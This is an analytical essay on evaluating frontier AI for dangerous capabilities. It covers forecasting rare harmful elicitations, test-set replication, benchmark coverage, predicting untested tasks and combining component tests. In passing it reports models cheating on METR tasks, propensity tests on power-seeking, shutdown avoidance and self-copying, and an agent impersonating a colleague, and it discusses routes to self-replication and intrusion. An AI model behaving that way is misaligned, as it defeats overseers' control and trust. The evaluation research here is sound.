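In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that would not refuse wrote 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues took between 100 and 1,000 of these and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

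Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, rising to 86 percent when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. Some of the misses must have been very large, because the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. The bell curve did worse, with an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for their method. This difference matters more than the averages because underestimates would falsely reassure a developer.

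In a second experiment, on propensities, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions of the kind a company might give a model, such as to act as a health assistant. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. They caution that the answers might not reflect what a model does when it isn't given two options.

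The evidence has several gaps. All the models were from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, which are now old. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes little compute, instead of whether the answer would help anyone. A smaller study sampled many full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest elicitation probability would pass one half. The line also depends on only ten values, so a different set of test queries can change its slope.

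The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect this to work but were unable to check it. They also assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as queries in the test. That assumption fails if people adapt their requests to what the model will answer. The method partly makes up for having too few items, but it relies on representative sampling as much as the 3/n bound does.

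### Building the same test twice

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) carefully rebuilt the test set for ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark. They took new photographs from Flickr, the same website as the originals, choosing ones uploaded at around the same time. Online workers then picked out the pictures that matched each label, following the original instructions.

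The drop of 11 to 14 percentage points was far larger than the point or two that chance could explain with 10,000 new pictures. The best model fell from 83 to 72 percent. The ranking held, and a simple formula predicted the new accuracy well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points

Overfitting does not seem to explain the drop in scores, even though researchers had tuned models against the old test for years and its items were no longer independent of the models. If overfitting were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, but models with higher scores lost slightly less.

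Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder. To see how much the selection of pictures mattered, they built three versions of the test from the same pool. All the pictures had correct labels, and the versions differed only in how readily workers had matched the pictures to those labels. On one version, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. On another it was 3.2 points lower, and on the third it was 2.1 points higher. The gap between the versions was larger than the gap between nearly all the neural networks in the study.

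Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found out why even the most closely matched version was too hard. Recht and colleagues had matched new pictures to old ones by the share of workers who selected them, but their estimates of that share were noisy because they used only about ten workers per picture. Since the pool probably contained more hard pictures than ImageNet did, some that seemed to match were hard pictures that an unusually large share of their ten workers happened to select. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times and keeping those that always land heads. Those coins seem biased, but they would land heads only about half the time if flipped again.

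Engstrom and colleagues measured the pictures again, using 40 workers per picture. Workers selected the old pictures 85.2 percent of the time and the new ones 80.7 percent. After they corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

So the models generalized better than the first result suggested. But this is little reassurance to someone who has to rely on a score, because a team that was trying hard to reproduce a test had unknowingly made a harder one.

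Freiesleben and Zezulka cite later image collections on which accuracy also dropped sharply while model rankings stayed stable. Stable rankings don't help with a safety threshold, which depends on absolute accuracy. With a cutoff of 80 percent, the best ImageNet model would have passed on the old pictures and failed on the new ones.

In a dangerous capability evaluation, a low score is reassuring. If two teams write laboratory questions in good faith and one team's turn out harder, the same model might need extra safeguards according to the easier test but not the harder one. Neither team could tell from its own results which level of difficulty was right. Results from image classifiers of the 2010s don't show how large this effect would be for language models, but a developer who sets a cutoff should allow for more than sampling error. On the new ImageNet test, sampling error was about one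 point, which would have made the score seem very precise.

### What the domain leaves out

Even a perfect random sample supports conclusions only about the domain it came from. The code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act lists capabilities and propensities for developers to consider when they assess whether a model poses systemic risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how many questions in six well-known benchmarks test for anything on that list. They had a language model classify all 194,955 questions, after comparing its judgments with those of human experts on a sample of 597.

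The model found no questions about self-replication, self-improvement, evading human oversight or automating AI research. It found 31 on offensive hacking and 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. More than half of the questions counted as tests of hallucination, largely because the classification treated wrong answers to factual questions as hallucinations.

Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks that developers commonly report, plus one newer exam, and left out those that only test coding or mathematics. They acknowledge that companies also commission specialized evaluations from outside groups such as METR, which their count excludes. The classifier missed about a quarter of the capability labels that the experts had assigned. The zeros therefore apply only to six general benchmarks and do not show that nobody tests for self-replication. Caban's *Measurement Without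 Validity* (2026) nevertheless reports the result as zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus", itself a generalization from six benchmarks that were not chosen at random.

Even with those limits, the finding is a problem for anyone who cites general benchmarks as evidence of safety. If the classification is right, a model could answer all 194,955 questions and its score would not generalize to any task involving self-replication. To make a claim about self-replication, a developer would need tests designed to measure it, or grounds for predicting it from performance on other kinds of tasks.

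## How performance on untested tasks is predicted

A score of 70 percent depends on both the model and the questions. To predict how the model will do on a task nobody has given it, a developer has to separate what the model can do from what the task requires. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, which differ mainly in what the developer has to know about the untested task. That difference matters a lot if the task is too dangerous to run.

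### Rating what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) rates each test item on 18 scales. Eleven cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences. The last two cover how unusual the item is and how long it takes, which can make an item harder without requiring more skill. A rating of 0 means no demand, and 5 or more means very high demand. With each step up a scale, about a tenth as many people should be able to solve the item, but this is a rule of thumb that nobody has yet calibrated on real populations.

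In the version that appeared in Nature, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026), they applied the scales in four steps:

1. GPT-4o, a language model, rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, using a written guide for each scale.
2. Fifteen language models answered the items.
3. For each model and scale, the researchers plotted the success rate against the level of demand, leaving out items on which some other demand was higher. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the points. The model's ability on that scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.
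4. For each model, they trained a statistical classifier that takes an item's ratings, plus a figure for how hard the answer is to guess, and returns the chance that the model will get it right.

A made-up case with two demands shows how this works. Suppose the laboratory model has an ability of 4 in scientific knowledge and 2.5 in logical reasoning. Subtract each demand from the matching ability, and let m be the smaller of the two margins. A simple rule, much cruder than the trained classifier, would be:

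chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

| Question | Knowledge demand | Reasoning demand | Smaller margin | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a common reagent | 2 | 1 | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 | 82% |
| Recall an obscure property of an enzyme | 4 | 1 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 50% |
| Work out why an experiment failed twice | 3 | 4 | 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 | 18% |

If the hundred questions contained 74 like the first, 15 like the second and 11 like the third, the model would score about 70. With 11 like the first and 74 like the third, it would score about 30, though its abilities would be the same. A developer could forecast how well the model would diagnose failed experiments from the two abilities, but not from the score of 70 alone.

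Real models show the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues compared four benchmarks that supposedly measure reasoning. One small model, trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1, scored 90.5 percent on GSM8K's school mathematics but only 13.3 percent on a set of hard Olympiad problems. Its quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning abilities were all between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem requires 2 or less on each of these scales, while the hard Olympiad problems require around 4 and sometimes 5. The model also did slightly worse on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, than on an easier Olympiad set. GPQA requires less reasoning than that set but more scientific knowledge, even though it is known as a reasoning test.

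To find out whether the ratings predict anything new, they trained the classifier on some items and tested it on others. Its results, averaged over the 15 models, were:

| Items to predict | Discrimination | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New items from tasks in the training data | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Items from tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Items from whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 0.04 |

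Discrimination is the chance that the classifier rates an item the model got right as easier for the model than an item it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual success rate. A developer who used only the model's average score would give every item the same chance of success, so discrimination would be 0.5. The researchers also trained a language model to predict success from the text of the questions. It matched the ratings on familiar tasks, but its discrimination dropped to 0.79 on new ones.

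This is probably the best evidence that results on some items can predict success on unfamiliar ones. The method is also attractive for safety work because rating a task requires only a description of it. A developer could rate the steps of a dangerous procedure and compare the ratings with the model's abilities, without asking the model to carry out the steps.

The forecast would still go well beyond the evidence. Zhou and colleagues used text questions with answers that a language model could grade, and they excluded tasks that call for long responses. They have no scale for handling equipment or working through a computer network. Very few of their questions are at level 5 or above, so ability scores above 5 for the strongest models come from extending a curve past the data. They attribute part of the drop on new benchmarks to combinations of demands that the training data did not cover,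 and a dangerous procedure may well involve such a combination.

Rating the items could also be a problem. Five of the researchers checked GPT-4o's ratings on a sample of items and mostly agreed with them, but reported gaps in their own knowledge on the hardest items. The researchers also dropped about 1 percent of items because GPT-4o returned no usable rating, in some cases because OpenAI's content filter had flagged the item. A developer who wanted ratings for items about growing a virus would often run into that filter.

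### Using human time as the only demand

METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, uses a single demand, which is how long the task takes a skilled person. It measures or estimates that time for each task in its suite, has the model attempt the tasks, and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls h the model's time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person two hours, and it may also fail some ten-minute tasks. With logarithms to base 2 and a β of 0.69 (chosen here for easy arithmetic), it would succeed at 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour ones.

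The calculation works well when the suite has many tasks that the model usually completes and many that it usually fails. METR's suite has 228 tasks, but only five take a person 16 hours or longer. Once a model succeeds at most of the shorter tasks, the horizon estimate depends on those five and on the assumed shape of the curve. In May 2026, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

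Small choices about scoring can change an estimate greatly. METR's time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated. Someone with a safety threshold of 40 hours could not tell from these results whether the model had exceeded it.

A developer could in principle estimate how long a dangerous task takes a person and look up the model's chance of success on the curve. But the curve is based on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, and human time is a poor guide to difficulty in other kinds of work. A biologist growing a cell culture spends much of the time waiting for cells to grow, which is not hard for a model. Handling the cells might take only minutes, yet a novice advised by the model might find it impossible.

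### Inferring one ability from many scores

Latent-factor models need no ratings of tasks, because they infer hidden quantities from the scores themselves. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumed that one number captures how capable a model is and another captures how difficult a benchmark is. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to fit this formula:

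score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the earlier formulas. If capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50 percent. GPT-4o had a fitted capability of 1.77, and GPT-5 had 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula would predict a score of 33 percent for GPT-4o and 88 percent for GPT-5.

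Most of the models had taken only some of the benchmarks, and the formula can fill in the missing scores. Ho and colleagues also checked whether capability predicts METR's time horizons, which are not among the benchmarks. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60 percent of the models for which they had both, and tested it on the rest. The R², which is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for, was 0.85. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than guessing the average for every model, and a negative value means they are worse than that.

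Single benchmarks mostly did worse. The median R² was 0.62 among the 18 benchmarks with enough data, and GPQA Diamond, a selection of GPQA's questions, reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but a high figure is easy to get by luck with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix reported problems in real software, had a negative R², which is surprising because METR's tasks are also largely about software.

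One number can't show which kinds of tasks a model is unusually good or bad at. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The preliminary analysis of four benchmarks that included reasoning models suggests that a single dimension now explains less of the variation in scores than it used to.

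The formula can't predict performance on a dangerous task that no model has attempted, because the task's difficulty and slope have to be estimated from scores on it. If a few older models have attempted the task, the formula could help forecast how a newer one would do. But Ho and colleagues warn that they probably overestimate the difficulty of benchmarks on which few models have done well. A developer who relied on such an overestimate would expect models to keep failing the task for longer than they will.

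### Starting from a theory of the ability

Freiesleben proposes starting with theory and using test scores later. His four-step procedure is based on Cronbach and Meehl's idea of a nomological network, the web of relations that gives a construct its meaning. Researchers first write down how the construct relates to particular tasks and to other constructs. For reasoning, they might borrow a psychological theory that says reasoning consists of tasks such as continuing a sequence or solving a logical puzzle, correlates with working memory, and is independent of emotional intelligence.

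They then build a benchmark for each task and check it in several ways, for instance by comparing it with an independent benchmark for the same task. They combine the task scores into a reasoning score and look at how it correlates with scores for other abilities across many models. Reasoning scores should rise with scores for working memory but not with those for emotional intelligence.

The last step is to deal with results that don't fit the theory. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that language models can be very good at reasoning and very poor at working memory, which contradicts it. Either the benchmarks are bad or the theory is wrong for language models, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because machine learning has less experience with test design than psychology does.

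A network that survived this process would give a reason to expect success on related tasks that nobody has tried. Researchers can also test far more of its relations in language models than in people, who won't sit through hundreds of tests. But Freiesleben's proposal is conceptual and includes no new data, so nobody knows how accurate its predictions would be. The network would also predict a direction more readily than an amount, and a safety threshold depends on the amount. For instance, it might predict that models with better reasoning should be better at planning an intrusion, but not whether a given model is good enough to complete one.

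### Checking a safe task against its neighbors

The methods described so far try to describe what a model can do in general. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) ask more narrowly when a harmless proxy task can stand in for a particular dangerous one. They study uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the AI system than without it.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing every task by a list of features. Their example has 18, including the expertise a task takes, the fields of knowledge it draws on, the tools it needs, and how easily others could detect it. A formula combines the lists for two tasks into an index of similarity. Before extending findings from a proxy task to a dangerous one, researchers would have to show that results on the proxy predict results on similar tasks that they can safely run. They suggest requiring an R² above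 0.25 on data not used to fit the prediction.

This demand is sensible, and few proxies in use today have met anything like it, but the threshold is low. A prediction with an R² of 0.25 leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained, and its typical error is only about 13 percent smaller than that from always guessing the average. The appendix sets an even lower threshold, a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06 and reduces the typical error by about 3 percent. A proxy that meets either threshold could show that two tasks have something in common, but a developer couldn't use it to say with any confidence that a model falls below a dangerous level.

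The appendix also works through a biological example. The proxy is designing a way to make a harmless protein from mail-order materials, and the target is planning how to acquire materials that could also serve a weapon. The similarity index comes out at 0.78, and a second formula converts that into an 88 percent chance that the proxy is good enough:

P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(0.75 + 1.59 × 0.78))) ≈ 0.88

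Vaccaro and colleagues say they made up the values 0.75 and 1.59 to illustrate the method, so the 88 percent is not a finding about the two tasks. With the same values, a proxy that had nothing in common with its target would still get a 68 percent chance of being valid.

Real values would have to come from pairs of tasks on which researchers had measured uplift for both the proxy and the target. Since they can't measure the target for the worst harms, they could calibrate the formula on milder pairs, such as two ordinary laboratory procedures, and assume that similarity means the same thing when the target is a weapon. There is little reason to expect a proxy to predict a dangerous task if it fails to predict nearby harmless ones. Passing that test justifies some trust in the proxy, but using it to predict the dangerous task is still an extrapolation.

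Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a related way to keep up with new models: fitting a regression that forecasts uplift from ordinary benchmark scores. This would require a good supply of uplift studies. Their table lists nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, but only one has publicly available data.

### When a higher score doesn't carry over

All these methods assume that the relation between tasks in the old data will hold for the new model. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it holds when developers train a model to do well on one benchmark.

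The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 problems come from 12 software projects. Django, a toolkit for building websites, accounts for 46 percent of the problems. The researchers used seven publicly available models that other teams had trained further on this kind of problem. That training had raised the models' SWE-bench scores by 13 to 33 percentage points.

Shibaev and colleagues then tested the seven models on four other programming tasks. Three used Django's own code so that the material would be familiar. In these, the models had to write a missing method (a short unit of code) from its description, finish a half-written one, and repair a broken one. The fourth was LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles. If the extra training had made the models better at programming, at least the Django scores should have gone up.

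In 28 comparisons with the original models, scores fell 18 times and rose ten times. Six of the seven models improved at writing missing methods, by 0.3 to 4.7 points, but six got worse at finishing methods and six got worse at repairing them. The most striking case was OpenHands LM 32B, which had gained 30 points on SWE-bench but fell from 47.4 to 13.9 percent on repairs.

Some of the large drops happened because two models, including OpenHands LM, sometimes ignored instructions about how to answer. This only partly explains the failures, because most of the other models followed the instructions and still showed no consistent gains. The researchers themselves also trained models on each Django task. Scores on the trained task rose every time, but scores on the other tasks rose in 5 comparisons and fell in 13.

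All these models are small and openly available, and Shibaev and colleagues ran each test once, so differences of a point or two mean little. Their results don't show that frontier developers' broader training fails to carry over. They say that a model far stronger than another tends to be stronger on most tasks, but they think benchmarks become unreliable when models have similar scores or when someone has trained a model for the test.

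The result also matters for the forecasting methods. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, a gain of 30 points on SWE-bench would raise the estimate of general capability unless scores on other benchmarks offset it. Demand ratings offer some protection because they draw on many kinds of items, but they would also overstate an ability if most of the items used to measure it resembled the training material. A developer using either method should check the forecast against tasks that played no part in training the model.

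People can also underestimate a model's ability on an untested task, which is the error that worries a safety team. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one of the original models, solved only 7 percent of the SWE-bench problems, while Qwen3-32B solved 23 percent. But Qwen2.5-Coder-32B correctly finished 60.2 percent of the half-written Django methods, compared with 43.5 percent for Qwen3-32B, so anyone who had judged it the weaker programmer from the SWE-bench scores would have underestimated it on this task.

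## How component tests bear on a whole task

Many tasks that worry safety teams have a lot of steps, and testers often can't run them from start to finish because that would be illegal or dangerous. So they run component tests, each covering one skill or step the larger task requires, and try to work out what the results mean for the whole task.

Time is another reason to test parts. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that testing a coding agent on a whole task can take hours for a single problem. If the agent fails, the result may not show which part of the system was at fault. In four hours, testers could run a five-minute component test 48 times and get a decent estimate of how often the agent completes that step, but they would still have to infer whether it can do the whole task.

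### Multiplying the steps

The simplest way to combine component results is to multiply them. If a task has k steps, the model has to complete every one, and success at one step has no bearing on success at another, then:

P(whole) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here pᵢ is the chance that the model completes step i. If every step has the same success rate p, the chance of finishing is pᵏ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Length at which the chance falls below half |
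|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 37% | 69 steps |

A small improvement on each step can greatly improve performance on the whole task. When the success rate per step rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the chance of finishing a 50-step task rises from 8 to 61 percent. Someone who looked only at the component scores would see a four-point gain near the top of the scale and might conclude that progress was slowing.

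Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to get the longest task a model can finish with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Setting s to one half gives the last column of the table. Raising the success rate per step from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the task length about tenfold, to 693 steps.

Measurement errors grow in the same way. If a model completes a step in 95 of 100 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 89 to 98 percent. A developer who assumed the same rate for all ten steps would estimate the chance of finishing the task at anywhere from about 31 to 80 percent.

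In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) call the formula only a baseline because models can recover from errors and steps can depend on each other. Each of the formula's assumptions can be false, and in some of those cases the whole task is easier than the formula predicts.

### Starting states, retries and recovery

Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives the exact rate for the whole task if each rate covers only attempts in which every earlier step succeeded. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) defines the rates this way in its model of computer intrusion. Component tests usually measure success from a starting point the testers have prepared, with the right files in place and no alarms going off. In a real intrusion, the model would have to start step six from whatever it left behind at step five.

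Sinha and colleagues show that a model's accuracy on the first step of a task can be a poor guide to its accuracy over many steps. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. If its accuracy had been 99 percent on every turn, 86 percent of runs would still have been free of errors after 15 turns.

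Retries work in the other direction. If a model can try a step r times, and the attempts are independent, its chance of completing the step is:

1 − (1 − p)ʳ

A single retry raises the success rate on each step from 90 to 99 percent, which raises the chance of finishing ten steps from 35 to 90 percent. The effect on weaker models is even larger. A model that completes each step half the time would finish ten steps about once in a thousand runs, but with four attempts at each step it would finish 52 percent of the time. A developer who tested each step with one attempt and multiplied the results could greatly underestimate how often such a model finishes the task.

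A model can recover from a failure only if it notices the failure and can try again. It can usually retype a wrong password, but a clumsy attack may alert the defenders and end the attempt. Wang and colleagues illustrate the value of recovery with invented numbers. At each step, an error-free run has a 3 percent chance of developing an error, and a run with an uncorrected error has a 5 percent chance of failing for good. About 10 percent of runs survive for 100 steps if the model never corrects its errors, compared with about 60 percent if it has a 25 percent chance of correcting an error at each step.

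It is less clear how well real agents recover. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by systems of several agents. In 72 percent of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. This sample can't show how often agents recover, because it leaves out the runs that succeeded. The findings also rely on a language model's annotations.

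Earlier mistakes can make recovery harder. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong answers into a model's record of its previous turns, the model made more mistakes on later turns. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) also found that newer models adapted to their mistakes much better than an early version of GPT-4, which tended to repeat failed actions. A test that allows one attempt per step would miss that improvement.

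### When failures come together

If the steps depend on each other, their separate success rates only set limits on the whole. The chance of completing all ten is highest when the failures all fall in the same runs, and lowest when they are spread over as many runs as possible:

| Success rate per step | Lowest possible chance of finishing ten | If the steps are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
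| 0.90 | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 90% | 99% |

These limits assume that the rates from the component tests still apply within the whole task and that one failed step ends the run. If the model succeeds at each component at a rate of 0.90, the limits exclude almost no success rate for the whole task. At 0.99, the developer can be fairly sure that the model would finish the task most of the time.

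Failures often cluster because some targets are harder than others. If half of all company networks were poorly defended, a model might complete each step of a ten-step attack 99 percent of the time on those networks and 80 percent of the time on the rest. Its average success rate per step would be 89.5 percent, and raising that to the tenth power gives an estimate of 33 percent for the whole attack. But the model would complete the attack on 90 percent of the weak networks and 11 percent of the strong ones, or 51 percent overall.

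In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the multiplication to METR's time horizons. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Doubling the length of a task would then square the success rate, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work would have a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

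Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate falls as a task proceeds. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, and worse on short ones.

Zhao (2026) objects in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves cannot show what happens within a task, because METR observes each task at only one length. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. The company networks are an example. The explanation hardly matters to a developer forecasting average success over a varied set of long tasks, because simple multiplication gives too low a figure either way. It does matter when the developer is assessing one particular dangerous task, because that task may be hard all the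 way through.

Clustering also makes retries less useful. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs in which a model either succeeded every time or failed every time on 83 percent of tasks, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent. A model that has failed a task once is therefore more likely to fail it again than the retry formula assumes. In the extreme case, a model with a step rate of 0.50 could always succeed on half of the targets and never on the rest, so retries would not help.

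### One hard step, and people who can do it

An average over the steps can hide a bottleneck. A model that completes nine steps 99 percent of the time and the tenth only 10 percent of the time averages 90 percent, the same as a model that completes every step 90 percent of the time. But the first model has a 9 percent chance of finishing the task, while the second has a 35 percent chance. Making the other nine steps perfect would raise the first model's chance only to 10 percent, while raising its success rate on the hard step to 90 percent would bring it to 82 percent.

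This is a good reason to concentrate testing on the hardest steps. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) recommends this for cyberattacks and reports expert estimates of the relative resources each phase required in past cases. These estimates describe what has been hard for human attackers. A model may find some of those phases easy and get stuck on something that people do without thinking, so testers also need to look for bottlenecks in the model's own attempts.

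A step that stops the model protects people only if nobody else can do it. If the user does the hard step, the model has a 91 percent chance of completing the other nine steps. Testing the model alone would have made the user and model together look almost harmless.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that studies of harmful capability uplift compare three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. Component tests of a model cover only part of the second condition. Uplift also depends on who the people are, since a professional hacker and a beginner need help with different steps.

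### Joining the steps

Testers who divide a task into parts do some of the task themselves, because the model no longer has to decide which steps to take, in what order, or when each is finished. No component test measures the model's ability to make these decisions unless testers write one for that purpose.

*Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) shows how much a very small language model's success can depend on the software around it. On one kind of task, the model succeeded 5 percent of the time when it had to write out a complete operation for a computer to carry out. In that arrangement, 51 of its 88 outputs contained no readable operation. When the software supplied most of the operation and left the model a narrower choice, it succeeded 91 percent of the time. This was the widest gap the paper found, and larger models may need much less help, but a component test resembles the easier arrangement.

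An agent can fail in strange ways when it has to combine the steps of a task. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that worked in a simulated software company and had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It might well have passed separate tests of editing an account, sending a message and checking for an answer.

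Other people can also supply the plan. One skilled attacker could write software that breaks an intrusion into small requests, then share it with beginners who couldn't have worked out the sequence themselves. If a model passes tests of the separate steps but can't combine them, the developer can't assume that users will also be unable to combine them.

### When failing a part rules out the whole

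A model can pass every component test and still fail the whole task if it loses track of the plan or doesn't recover from an error. For example, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that a substantial gap remains between doing the component tasks of self-replication and self-replicating under realistic constraints.

Failing a part can support a stronger conclusion, but only if the part is necessary. Every route to the whole task must pass through it, and neither a person nor another tool can be able to supply it. Otherwise the model may simply go around. Anterola and colleagues give the example of an attacker who can get into a network either by phishing, which means tricking someone into giving access, or by exploiting a flaw in its software. If the two attempts are independent, the chance of getting in is:

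P(entry) = 1 − (1 − P(phishing)) × (1 − P(flaw))

A model that never successfully exploits a flaw but succeeds at phishing 60 percent of the time still breaks in 60 percent of the time. Many routes that rarely work can also add up to a good chance of success. If twenty independent routes each work 2 percent of the time, there is a 33 percent chance that at least one works.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *Declare and Justify* that a model's failure on a proxy task is a strong argument that it can't do the dangerous task only if the dangerous task requires success at the proxy. Developers commonly assume that a model that can't do the proxy probably can't do the dangerous task, but this doesn't follow if the model can do the dangerous task by a route the testers didn't anticipate.

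They think developers might be able to justify the assumption for misuse by people. The testers would have to understand the possible routes as well as the attacker does, which takes a lot of expertise, especially if the attacker is a government. For AI systems that act on their own, they don't see how anyone could justify it, because such a system might find a route that no human would take and that doesn't require the skill in the proxy.

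This doubt seems right about most of the tests that developers can run. The things any system would need are too general to test directly, so developers have to test specific tasks that a system might not need. To copy itself to another computer, for instance, a system must get access to one. A test might require it to rent a server with a stolen credit card, but a system that fails could still use a server that somebody left unprotected.

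The same problem affects forecasts about future models. Developers look for precursor capabilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop or add safeguards when these appear. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model will probably be able to do basic programming before it can write code with a complicated hidden back door. But they argue that nobody can yet rigorously establish such an order, and that a precursor and the dangerous capability might appear at the same time.

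They would require developers to publish these assumptions and defend them before outside experts, and would halt development if the defense was inadequate. One can reject this demanding standard and still accept their point about logic. A part that most known routes to completing the task require is still worth testing, since a model that fails it has fewer ways to succeed, but the developer can't describe that failure as proof that the model can't do the whole task.

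Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show where these assumptions would go in a written argument. Their template is for an inability argument, the part of a safety case that claims the system cannot do the harmful thing, even without safeguards. It makes two kinds of move:

- Decomposition divides a claim about the whole into claims about its parts. The developer must also claim that the list of parts is complete.
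- Substitution replaces a claim about a real skill, such as finding flaws in software, with a claim about performance on a set of test problems. The developer must also claim that the problems and test conditions represent the real thing.

Each added claim needs its own evidence. To keep the list manageable, Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest ways to cause harm and reason that a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This works if tasks that are easy for people are also easy for the system. Barnett and Thiergart question that assumption. For new kinds of attack that nobody can list in advance, the template relies on monitoring after release.

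### Scoring an attempt at the whole

Sometimes testers can build a safe copy of the whole task, such as a simulated company network. They then have to choose how to score attempts that get only part of the way.

Pass or fail is closest to what a safety team cares about, but it reveals little about models that nearly always fail. The alternative is to give partial credit for milestones. If a run stops at its first failed step, a ten-step task would give these results on average:

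| Success rate per step | Milestones reached, out of 10 | Runs that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 3% |
| 0.90 | 5.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 7.6 | 60% |

In ten runs, a tester would probably see no completions from a model with a per-step success rate of 0.50 or from one with a rate of 0.70, although the latter gets more than twice as far through the task. Milestones can therefore give an earlier warning than completions. But they are easy to misread, since a model that reaches 59 percent of the milestones finishes only 35 percent of its runs.

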